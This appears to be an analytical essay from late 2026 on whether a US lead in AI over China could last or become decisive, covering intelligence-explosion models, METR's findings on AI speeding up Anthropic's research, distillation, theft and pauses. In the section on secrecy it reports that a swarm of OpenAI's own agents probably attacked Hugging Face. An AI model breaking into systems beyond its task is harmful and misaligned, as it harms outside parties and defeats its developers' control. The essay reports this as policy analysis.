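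A widening capability gap does not imply a lengthening lag, though believers in the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe seem to assume it does. If the speed of each side's research depended only on the quality of its own AI, the follower would pass through every level the leader had passed through, at the same pace, and would always arrive the same number of months later. The capability gap would grow but the lag would not. To lengthen the lag, the leader needs a further advantage, such as more chips, or has to slow the follower down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises American policy for treating a temporary advantage in speed as a permanent strategic position, a similar mistake that it calls the "Durable Lead Assumption".

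The lag can also depend on the direction of counting. Epoch AI and CAISI count backwards, to when the leader had a model as good as the follower's. In a race, the lag that matters is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind on the backward count needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. It takes longer because 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less left to copy as it closes the gap. With the leader's computing power, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Gan took the six and 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the example shows that the two counts can differ but doesn't establish how much they differ for China.

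### When a larger gap is decisive

A large ratio doesn't by itself produce dominance. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country because both can threaten nuclear retaliation. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this. One reply in the discussion is that a country so far ahead economically would probably gain the technology to remove a rival's ability to retaliate at some point. That may be right, but the outcome would then depend on whether the leader could remove that ability, and the size of its economy would matter only as a means of doing so.

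Some level of AI may be decisive in itself, whatever the rival has. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that the idea of an AI race needs something like this, because a race, unlike ordinary economic growth, has a finish line. But they doubt that winning would allow complete domination of the losers. If such a level exists, a leader six months ahead reaches it six months before the follower, however fast AI progresses.

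AI might also reach the decisive level of capability early. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who finds it implausible that high-level AI would arrive before AI that could be decisive in the hands of capable, well-funded people. If he is right, AI could become decisive while growth is still fairly slow and the follower's systems are nearly as good as the leader's.

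*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu 2022), a student dissertation, argues that there need not be any such level, and that dominance usually depends on the gap between the leader and its rivals. Kokotajlo's Elo ratings also work this way. If so, the speed of growth matters a great deal. Suppose the leader needs twice the follower's capability to dominate it. In the earlier example, where the leader stops improving one month before T, it has at least that advantage from six months before T until four months after. Those ten months are longer than its six-month lead. If capability instead grew exponentially and doubled once a year, the same lead would never make the leader more than about 1.4 times as capable as the follower, so it would have no opportunity to dominate.

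Even so, Wu points out that the follower needs only enough power to make the leader's attempt to dominate fail, which usually takes less time to acquire than the power to dominate. Issawiki guesses that Christiano has similar reasons for doubting that one project would win: the runners-up would have AI nearly as good as the leader's, could fight back fairly well, and would soon reach the leader's current level.

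The number of months this leaves the leader depends on how quickly it can get from the capability needed for defence to the capability needed for a successful attack. Suppose an attacker needs four times the capability that a defender needs, and the follower is six months behind. If capability doubles every six months, the leader takes 12 months to get from one level to the other. The follower can defend itself after six, so the leader is never able to attack successfully. If capability doubles every month, the leader takes two months, and then has four months in which it can attack and the follower can't yet defend itself. Even faster growth would bring that period closer to six months but not beyond it, because the follower becomes able to defend itself six months after the leader does.

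## How fast AI progress could become once AI does the research

The effective compute that goes into developing AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months. Forecasts of much faster growth usually rest on a software intelligence explosion, in which AI takes over AI research and keeps improving AI software without needing more chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates that progress over a year could easily be three times as fast as it has been and might be ten times as fast, but that 30 times as fast would need a radically new approach to AI.

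### The Forethought model

The model begins when AI can do all the research at an AI company. Forethought supposes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as the person but thinking 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. Its stock of chips stays fixed from then on. The AI researchers run experiments and find better software, which lets them do more research on the same chips and improve the software again.

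Research would speed up by less than 900 times, because the AI researchers would duplicate one another's work and share the same chips for experiments. Five human researchers surveyed guessed that AI progress as a whole would become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average guess of 5. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to growing compute, so it converts that average into a tenfold speed-up for software alone. A simple economic formula gives 15. Forethought chose a deliberately cautious range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

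What happens after that jump depends on the returns to research, which Forethought calls r. If the total research effort to date doubles, software doubles r times. "Software" here means the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run, with gains in quality or speed counted as extra researchers. Each doubling of software therefore doubles the workforce, while further improvements get harder to find. If r is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the harder problems, and progress speeds up. The rule is

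next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)),

where p, with a median of 0.3, measures how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. Before automation, software doubled every three months, by Forethought's estimate. An eightfold speed-up cuts that to 11 days. With r at its median of 1.2, the next doubling takes about 3 per cent less time than the last. With r at 0.6, it takes 15 per cent more.

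To reach 1.2, Forethought started with data on computer vision, in which each doubling of the number of researchers came with 1.4 doublings of efficiency. It raised the figure to 4 to allow for improvements that the data left out, then lowered it in stages because the supply of chips would be fixed and easy discoveries would run out. Its final range is 0.4 to 3.6, which implies about a 40 per cent chance that progress slows after the initial jump.

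Software improvement must also reach a limit. Forethought puts it 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond the first AI that can automate research. It estimates that training such an AI would take 100 to a million times the computation a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning, and guesses that the best possible software would be 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain. In the model, r falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, so in the median case most of the speed comes from the initial jump rather than the feedback.

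Forethought ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. The results, in years of progress at the recent pace, are:

| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | about 60% | about 40% |
| 10 years or more | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of combined progress from software and compute. The model holds compute constant, so making three years of overall progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

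The probabilities apply only if AI fully automates research and nobody pauses to check whether the next system is safe. Forethought doesn't "put much faith in the specific numbers" and considers the distance to the limit especially uncertain. Some of its simplifications probably make the explosion look too big. For example, earlier AI may already have found the easy improvements. Holding compute constant has the opposite effect, because companies would presumably keep buying chips. The results hardly changed when Forethought accounted for the time it takes to train new models, since developers could use some of their software gains to speed up training.

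### What a lag would buy

With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a lag of L months means a capability ratio of 10^(L/12), or 10^(mL/12) if progress is m times as fast. The table applies this formula rather than reporting results from Forethought's simulations, and it assumes that both sides progress at the same pace.

| Pace of progress | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
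| Recent pace | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Twice as fast | 3.2 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| Three times as fast | 5.6 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| Ten times as fast | 320 times | 100,000 times | 10 billion times |

A thousandfold increase is about three years of progress at the recent pace. Getting from GPT-2, which wrote passable paragraphs, to ChatGPT took roughly that long, and so did getting from ChatGPT to o3. If progress were three times as fast, a country one year behind would trail the leader by a gap like the one between ChatGPT and o3, but both would have started from AI that already matched the best human researchers.

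Averaging progress over a year may understate the advantage of a short lead. In about seven in ten of the simulations that fit three years of progress into one, that progress happens within four months, at nine times the recent pace. A leader four months ahead would then finish all of it before the follower started. The million-fold advantage that Davidson attributed to a six-month lead requires 12 times the recent pace for six months, which is possible in the model but well above its median.

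The ratio between leader and follower also can't exceed the total progress made during the intelligence explosion. A ten-billion-fold lead would require ten orders of magnitude of progress, and the limit may be only six orders of magnitude away. Once the leader reaches that limit, a follower progressing at the same pace catches up after a delay equal to its original lag. The two then differ only in their chips, unless the leader has used that time to do something irreversible.

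### What a follower with less compute loses

A shortage of compute delays the follower's start. With a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower needs software ten times as efficient to train an equally good model. If software accounts for half of recent progress, software efficiency grows about 3.2-fold a year, and a tenfold improvement takes two years. China's measured lag is much shorter than two years, probably because its developers copy methods and can put most of their chips into a few models.

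A follower short of compute would also improve more slowly once its AI took over the research. With Forethought's median values, the pace of software progress is proportional to the compute available for experiments raised to the power 0.3, so a tenth of the compute halves the pace. Researchers whom the AI Futures Project interviewed for its scenario *AI 2027* similarly expected to progress 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the compute.

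That holds the number of researchers fixed. AI researchers also run on chips, so a country with a tenth of the chips would have about a tenth as many AI researchers, which halves the pace again. The next table extends Forethought's formula to a race in which the follower starts six months late and the leader takes 12 months to get from automated research to a much higher level. The shares of compute correspond to the lowest and highest estimates of America's advantage over China, with a round number between them.

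| Follower's share of the leader's compute | Pace if only experiments suffer | Pace if it also has fewer AI researchers | Lag at the higher level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2.5 | 76% | 58% | 10 to 15 months |
| 1/10 | 50% | 25% | 18 to 42 months |
| 1/16 | 44% | 19% | 22 to 57 months |

A six-month lag could therefore become a lag of several years by the end, even though both sides would be using AI to speed up their research. This is a stronger case for a lasting lead than the claim that better AI automatically makes the lag grow, but it depends on the leader having more chips and the follower having to discover everything for itself. The chips must also be compared between competing projects, so China would be better placed if it pooled its chips while American companies divided theirs.

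### How fast others expect it to be

Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive applies only "if there is a rapid intelligence explosion", as Amadori and colleagues quote him. Forethought thinks the advance he has in mind, from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman AI, might take three years of progress. It estimates a 40 per cent chance that this much progress would happen within four months once AI has automated research. These estimates make his claim about capability quite plausible, but Forethought's model doesn't cover whether superhuman AI would settle a contest between states.

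In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one that takes "minutes, hours, or days", and Forethought reads him as finding days or weeks plausible. At that speed, a one-month lead would be as good as a one-year lead, because the leader would finish long before the follower began. Forethought's own estimates are much slower. They draw on measured returns to machine learning research, while the older arguments relied more on analogies with evolution, chess programs and economic growth.

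Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, as Forethought summarises them, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue past a tenfold gain in software efficiency. If they are right, the explosion could make the leader's software at most ten times as efficient as the follower's, however far ahead the leader was, and the rest of its advantage would have to come from chips.

Much of this disagreement is about experiments. Forethought assumes that extra labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, though with diminishing returns. Researchers can choose experiments more carefully, run them at a smaller scale and make fewer mistakes. If each advance instead needs a certain number of large experiments, adding a million AI researchers would mostly leave more of them waiting for chips. This would slow the leader, but it would slow a follower with fewer chips even more.

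Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that tests limit even a superintelligent researcher. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, simulated researchers who try out ideas one at a time. A researcher with intelligence β picks the best available idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a share q of the ideas are productive, each pick succeeds with probability

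β + (1 − β)q.

Luuk set β, which represents intelligence in the model, to 0.1 for an ordinary researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. When no ideas were designed to be duds, the superintelligent researcher finished only 1.8 times as fast. When three-quarters were duds, it finished 7.5 times as fast, but only because the ordinary researcher wasted more time. The superintelligent researcher's own time rose from 12 steps to 13. Luuk describes a "fast-takeoff dilemma" in which intelligence makes a big difference only where there is a lot to test, but progress is slow even for the most intelligent researcher if each test takes weeks. When Luuk made each test take 100 times as long, to represent physical experiments, a researcher that always chose the best idea needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 in the digital version.

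The size of the speed-up depends largely on the numbers Luuk put in, which cap it at nine (0.9 divided by 0.1). He says that the simulation isn't a model of real AI systems and leaves out competitive races. His dilemma is a good reason to doubt that new physical technology will arrive within days. It is a weaker objection to fast progress in AI software, because he accepts that purely digital work can escape the bottleneck when tests are quick. The dilemma also doesn't show that a lead is worth little. If a superintelligent researcher does in one year what takes an ordinary researcher seven and a half, progress is slow by Bostrom's standards, but the country with the better AI still finishes far ahead unless its rival gets equally good AI in the meantime.

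### The evidence in late 2026

Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which it would reach when its AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company reported in August 2026 that it didn't believe its models had reached this threshold. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is a loose term for AI improving itself.) Anthropic then gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, 11 weeks of access to its internal data and staff.

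METR reported in November that progress had roughly doubled in speed. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges more broadly that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributes about 80 per cent of it to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. METR's companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

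This was more than some well-informed people had expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The blogger also points out that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models that Anthropic hasn't released.

There are good reasons for caution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at the time and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development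 amid slowdown calls*, METR takes no payment from AI companies but does accept free use of their models. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

It is also hard to tell how much faster the research itself has become. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR regards these polls as very weak evidence. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

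Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that research work must have sped up by far more than the twofold overall figure, because AI assistance doesn't supply more chips or data. By Forethought's numbers, if software accounts for half of progress and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, software progress must become three times as fast for overall progress to become twice as fast. That would take about nine times as much labour if the increase came from researchers thinking faster, or about 40 times as much if it came from more researchers working in parallel. The employees' figure of 12 falls within that range, which is weak supporting evidence.

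Progress can become faster without continuing to accelerate on its own. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out what continued acceleration would require. Suppose that algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. This changes the rate of new discoveries directly by a per cent, usually well under 1 because ideas get harder to find. It also makes AI b per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability raises the rate of discovery by c per cent. With people and chips held constant, progress keeps accelerating only if

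a + bc > 1.

They calculate that each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They say it has been rising, but that a shortage of people, data or any of several kinds of compute could lower it again. They also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones, because AI could get much better at improving AI software without improving as much at other valuable work. A leader might then have a huge advantage in effective compute but a much smaller one in anything it could use against a rival.

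Their September estimate predates METR's report but doesn't conflict with it. AI may have doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic while the feedback is still too weak to keep progress accelerating without more chips and people. The 9 per cent figure doesn't contradict Forethought's median either, because Forethought models a company that has automated all its research, which Anthropic hasn't done. According to Infobae, Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, though METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that finding.

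Even a twofold speed-up makes a lead worth more. If growth in effective compute has sped up as much as growth in benchmark scores, a six-month lag now means a tenfold difference in effective compute, up from about threefold. If Chinese developers are still moving at the old pace, they are also falling further behind. In six months, the leader makes what would have been a year's progress at the old pace, while the follower makes half a year's. A follower that was 6 months from the leader's level at the start of that period would be 12 months from it at the end.

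Other American companies may be speeding up too. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028. In the personal newsletter *2027*, therandomarchivist quotes Sergey Brin of Google as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". Nobody outside these companies has measured their progress as closely as METR measured Anthropic's, and there is no comparable study of a Chinese laboratory.

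Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". He defended the removal of evidence from METR's report partly by arguing that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). If a description of Anthropic's methods would help competitors that much, its advantage in research speed will last only as long as it can keep those methods secret.

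## What shortens or lengthens a lead

A follower rarely has to discover for itself everything the leader knows. It can read published research, hire people who have worked for the leader, train its own models on the answers the leader's models give, or steal the leader's models. Much of the disagreement about whether an American lead will last concerns how many of these methods the United States can block.

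### Research, costs, staff and chips

The cheapest way for a follower to catch up is to read and download what others publish. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, reports that developers released 65.7 per cent of new foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks) openly in 2023, up from 44.4 per cent in 2022. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, developers elsewhere built a family of models on it. Open release matters less to the American lead now that the best American models are closed, and American developers also use open Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a report that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to generate some of its early training data.

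A follower also pays less than the leader did for an equally good model. According to Abiri, training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, a fall of about 70 per cent a year. At that rate, a developer that matches the leader's model six months later pays 55 per cent of what the leader paid, and one that takes a year pays 30 per cent. But the leader's costs fall just as fast, and it can spend the savings on a better model. Cheaper training therefore lets a poorer follower reach each level eventually, but doesn't bring it closer to the frontier.

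Researchers who change jobs can shorten a lead because they take knowledge with them. Contracts can forbid them to hand over code but can't make them forget which approaches failed. Abiri cites a finding that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, but many of them work in the United States. When they move between American companies, they narrow the gaps between those companies, and they shorten China's lag only if they go to work for a Chinese one.

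This knowledge is of little use without chips. According to Anthropic, American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that in July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and of using more of them in Thailand. Even so, Moonshot had to stop accepting new users within days of releasing Kimi K3 because it had too little computing power to serve them.

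### Distillation

Companies routinely distil their own models, training a smaller, cheaper model on a larger one's answers. The dispute is over Chinese laboratories distilling American models without permission. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the government to act against the practice, describes four ways to use the stronger model. A laboratory can have it write practice problems and solutions, trick it into revealing its step-by-step reasoning, have it remove bad material from the laboratory's training data, or have it mark the weaker model's attempts at difficult problems.

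In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly used resellers. The company said it had matched some of the traffic to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. None of the three laboratories had replied when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

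The White House also said in July that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Ryan Greenblatt found that Kimi K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The company said it had disrupted a campaign dating back to July and found related activity among more than 15,000 users, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. A month later, anonymous sources claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. Nobody has published technical records that would confirm this.

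Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's performance came from distillation. UDN's *Kimi K3遭控蒸餾Claude 月之暗面：性能源自三大自研技術* quotes Moonshot's head of business, Huang Zhenxin, who credits three of the company's own inventions. One is a training method that he says gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) as others get out of 40 trillion. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the American allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. The ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use.

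Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers outside China also thought the evidence was lacking. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had good reason to welcome the charge, but he said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on his company's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

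Chinese laboratories have probably distilled American models on a large scale, since several companies report similar campaigns. How much they gained is far less clear, and Moonshot could have both distilled Claude and invented better training methods. Fable 5 had been public for only 37 days when Kimi K3 came out, which is long enough to influence the last stages of K3's training but probably not the earlier ones.

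CNAS argues that the gains must be substantial because the amounts of data are so large, but this argument is much stronger for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. It says that even split three ways, this is orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used to train DeepSeek's R1. An equal share would actually be about 8 to 21 times as much, and the shares were far from equal. MiniMax accounted for 13 million exchanges. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000, which at average length would come to between 1 and 4 billion tokens, less than R1's worked examples.

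### Why copying yields less than independent ability

A company that distils its own model can see more than an outsider can. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, which represents American AI companies, explains that an authorised developer may have access to the probability the model assigned to every possible word at each point in an answer. An outsider usually sees only the answer itself, and many American companies also hide the reasoning that led to it.

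Distilled answers also cover only the questions the copier thought to ask, so the copy may do worse on unfamiliar problems. This would fit the pattern CNAS describes, in which Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than on tests of abstract reasoning. But CNAS points out that Chinese models would show the same pattern if their developers had concentrated on skills that make money. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

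Copying therefore helps a follower stay close to the leader, but imitation alone can't take it past the leader. Using the stronger model to grade the weaker one's work is less limited, because the weaker model learns from its own attempts and might find solutions the stronger model would not have produced. The follower still needs chips to run those attempts, and Anthropic says that large-scale extraction of capabilities requires advanced chips too.

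The surest defence against distillation is not to sell the model, since a follower can't distil it until it is on sale. If copying takes four months, withholding the model for four months first doubles the lag to eight. But withholding models costs the laboratory revenue, and a competitor that sells sooner may earn more to spend on its next model.

### Theft, and secrecy once AI does the research

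Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model, including abilities that no set of questions would have revealed. For that model, the thief's lag falls to the time it takes to get it running. To build the next model, the thief still needs chips and an understanding of how the leader trained the stolen one. Stolen methods are more useful for this than stolen weights. Abiri notes that a 2023 breach at OpenAI exposed details of its AI development.

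Kokotajlo expects such leaks to become rare once AI systems do the research. Few people would then know the important secrets, so a rival would have few people to hire or bribe. It also couldn't plant a human spy in a team of AIs. He thinks it would be fairly easy to stop the AIs from leaking, and that a more advanced AI would protect its owner's computers well against a less advanced attacker.

He also argues that leaks would help rivals less. Suppose a rival needs six months to steal, understand and apply a secret, because people still have to do that work. In that time the leader now makes six months of progress, but if its research moved ten times as fast, it would make five years' worth at today's pace.

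Tom Davidson, in an exchange with Kokotajlo, agrees that spying and hacking would decline but suspects that they matter less than selling and publishing. A company with a very capable AI could make a lot of money by selling access to it, but foreign customers could then use it for their own research, including AI research. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories already use American models this way, in addition to distilling them. Kokotajlo replies that the leader would keep its best systems to itself and sell the second best. Holding back the best systems is easier for a company with no close competitors than for one that needs the money to stay ahead.

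Davidson's other objection is that a copier starts with clues. Other laboratories learned from OpenAI's public demonstration of its o3 model that such a model was possible, so they knew the approach was worth the money. If AI makes inventing 100 times faster, he sees no reason why copying should speed up less. Kokotajlo accepts this if both sides have similar AI. But he thinks that in a very fast takeoff, AI six months behind would be far too slow at copying, and whatever it copied would already be obsolete. Their disagreement is therefore partly about takeoff speed. Davidson's objection is much stronger if takeoff lasts several years, because a follower six months behind would then have nearly equal AI to do the copying.

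Kokotajlo is probably too optimistic about security. An automated laboratory has fewer people who could leak its secrets, but the weights of its AI researchers become a single target worth more than any document. Whoever steals them gets a copy of the leader's research staff. AIs may also be hard to contain. In its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Agents that can break into another company might also be able to leak secrets from their own.

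### Whether a lead erodes whatever the leader does

Abiri argues that AI advantages disappear too quickly to justify giving up safety rules for speed, because the country would be accepting permanent risks for a benefit that lasts months. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The gap shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. He reasons that if these advantages couldn't keep the gap open, a little more speed from deregulation won't either.

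Percentages exaggerate how far the gap has closed, though. The lag in months has been more persistent, averaging seven since 2023 on Epoch AI's measure. Chinese laboratories match each American model within months, but by then American laboratories usually have a better one. Abiri's evidence is good reason to doubt that any particular advance will stay exclusive for long, but it is much weaker evidence that the United States will lose its lead.

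Abiri also accepts that racing might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. His argument therefore works best against people who expect the lead itself to last. Someone who thinks six months would be enough to win can agree with everything he says about how leads erode and still want to race.

Anthropic blames the erosion of the lead on China's access to American chips and models, which it wants the government to close off. Abiri's figures come from years when both were fairly easy to get, so they can't show what would happen if China lost that access. He does cite a study of 30 semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents, but neither measures how many good AI chips China can make.

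Early evidence suggests that closing one company's models to distillers may do little for the national lead unless the others close theirs too. IBTimes UK reports that by late October 2026 Anthropic believed new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest from it by 90 to 99 per cent, but that the Chinese laboratories then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were looser. Distillers can also buy records of legitimate customers' conversations with American models, Tom's Hardware reports, and once one Chinese model has gained an ability, other Chinese laboratories can distil that model instead. The law was of limited help, since the export controls in force in June didn't cover unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*).

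Tighter controls would still leave some routes to catching up open. The United States can't stop training from getting cheaper or take back what researchers already know, and Chinese laboratories make discoveries of their own. Tighter controls could plausibly add some months to the lead, but there is much less reason to think they could make it permanent.

### Pauses

A leader can also shorten its lead by pausing work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for companies to coordinate on the pace of progress and for governments to cooperate.

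If the leader stops for p months and the follower keeps moving at a fraction f of its usual pace, the lead that remains is

L − f × p.

The fraction may well be below 1. Gan's follower, with less and less left to copy, took 12 months to make up a six-month lag, which is an average of half pace. For a lead of six months:

| Length of pause | Follower keeps its usual pace | Follower moves at half pace |
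|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 5.5 months left | 5.8 months left |
| 3 months | 3 months left | 4.5 months left |
| 6 months | level | 3 months left |
| 12 months | follower ahead by 6 months | level |
| 24 months | follower ahead by 18 months | follower ahead by 6 months |

The pauses of 2026 therefore sacrificed little progress, particularly as both companies stopped only part of their work. One company's pause also does not set the United States back if another equally advanced American laboratory carries on. A two-week pause would sacrifice more progress in a takeoff. A developer that stops for two weeks forgoes an increase in effective compute of about 9 per cent at the recent pace, but a 2.4-fold increase at ten times that pace.

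A slowdown that added a year or two for safety work would use up a six-month lead unless China also slowed down. If both countries slowed equally, the lead would still be six months. A country 18 months ahead could spend an extra year on safety work and still be six months ahead, which is one reason Amodei's call for a slower pace is compatible with his company's campaign for a longer lead. But that country could not then count on the full 18 months to build a decisive weapon and use it before the follower could counter it.

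## How quickly an AI lead becomes economic power

Countries that led the world in a new technology have usually lost their lead as others copied them. Sytsma (2026) gives Britain's machinery and American semiconductors as examples in an online summary of his paper, *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The paper works out what would have to be true for a lead in AI to widen instead. His model for RAND has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and begins once AI can do any job that a person can do. He argues that the economies of two countries with equally good AI could still diverge if one country uses much more of it.

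### The RAND model

Sytsma tracks three gaps between the blocs:

- x, the gap in technology, or how good each bloc's AI is;
- z, the gap in deployment, or how much of its work each economy gives to AI;
- h, the gap in hardware, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that AI runs on.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. At zero the blocs are level, at 0.69 the leader has twice as much, and at 4.6 it has a hundred times as much. With the notation slightly simplified, the gaps change each year as follows:

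change in x = φ + λ₁x + βz

change in z = ξ + ρx + λ₂z − τ × max(z − h, 0)

change in h = ψ + μy + λ₃h

The leader's head start comes from the terms φ, ξ and ψ, which represent advantages from outside the model, such as better research institutions or more helpful regulation. These advantages last for a set number of months and then fade.

The remaining terms describe feedback. λ₁ is negative if copying closes the technology gap, and positive if better AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap widens by itself. β measures how much a bloc's AI improves through use, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. λ₂ and λ₃ are always negative, because followers tend to catch up in deployment and hardware. τ is a braking term that applies only when the leader's advantage in deployment exceeds its advantage in hardware. The leader then learns only from the AI it has the hardware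 to run, so h replaces z in the first equation.

The remaining quantities are y, the gap in income, and μ, the rate at which extra income turns into extra hardware. If investment responds quickly, y is x + z (or x + h when hardware is scarce), but the income gap takes longer to open if investment responds slowly.

A lead can widen even when the follower copies successfully, so that both λ₁ and λ₂ are negative. If there is enough hardware, this happens when

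βρ > λ₁λ₂.

A lead in AI widens when the loop in which using AI improves it and better AI gets more use is stronger than rivals' copying and catching up. Suppose the leader is 65 per cent ahead in both technology and deployment, which is a gap of 0.5 in natural logarithms, and catching up closes a fifth of each gap a year. Let β and ρ be the strengths of the loop's two effects, of use on technology and of technology on use. If both are 0.3, each gap gains 0.15 a year from the loop and loses 0.10 to catching up, so the lead widens. If both are 0.1, each gap gains only 0.05 and still loses 0.10, so the lead shrinks.

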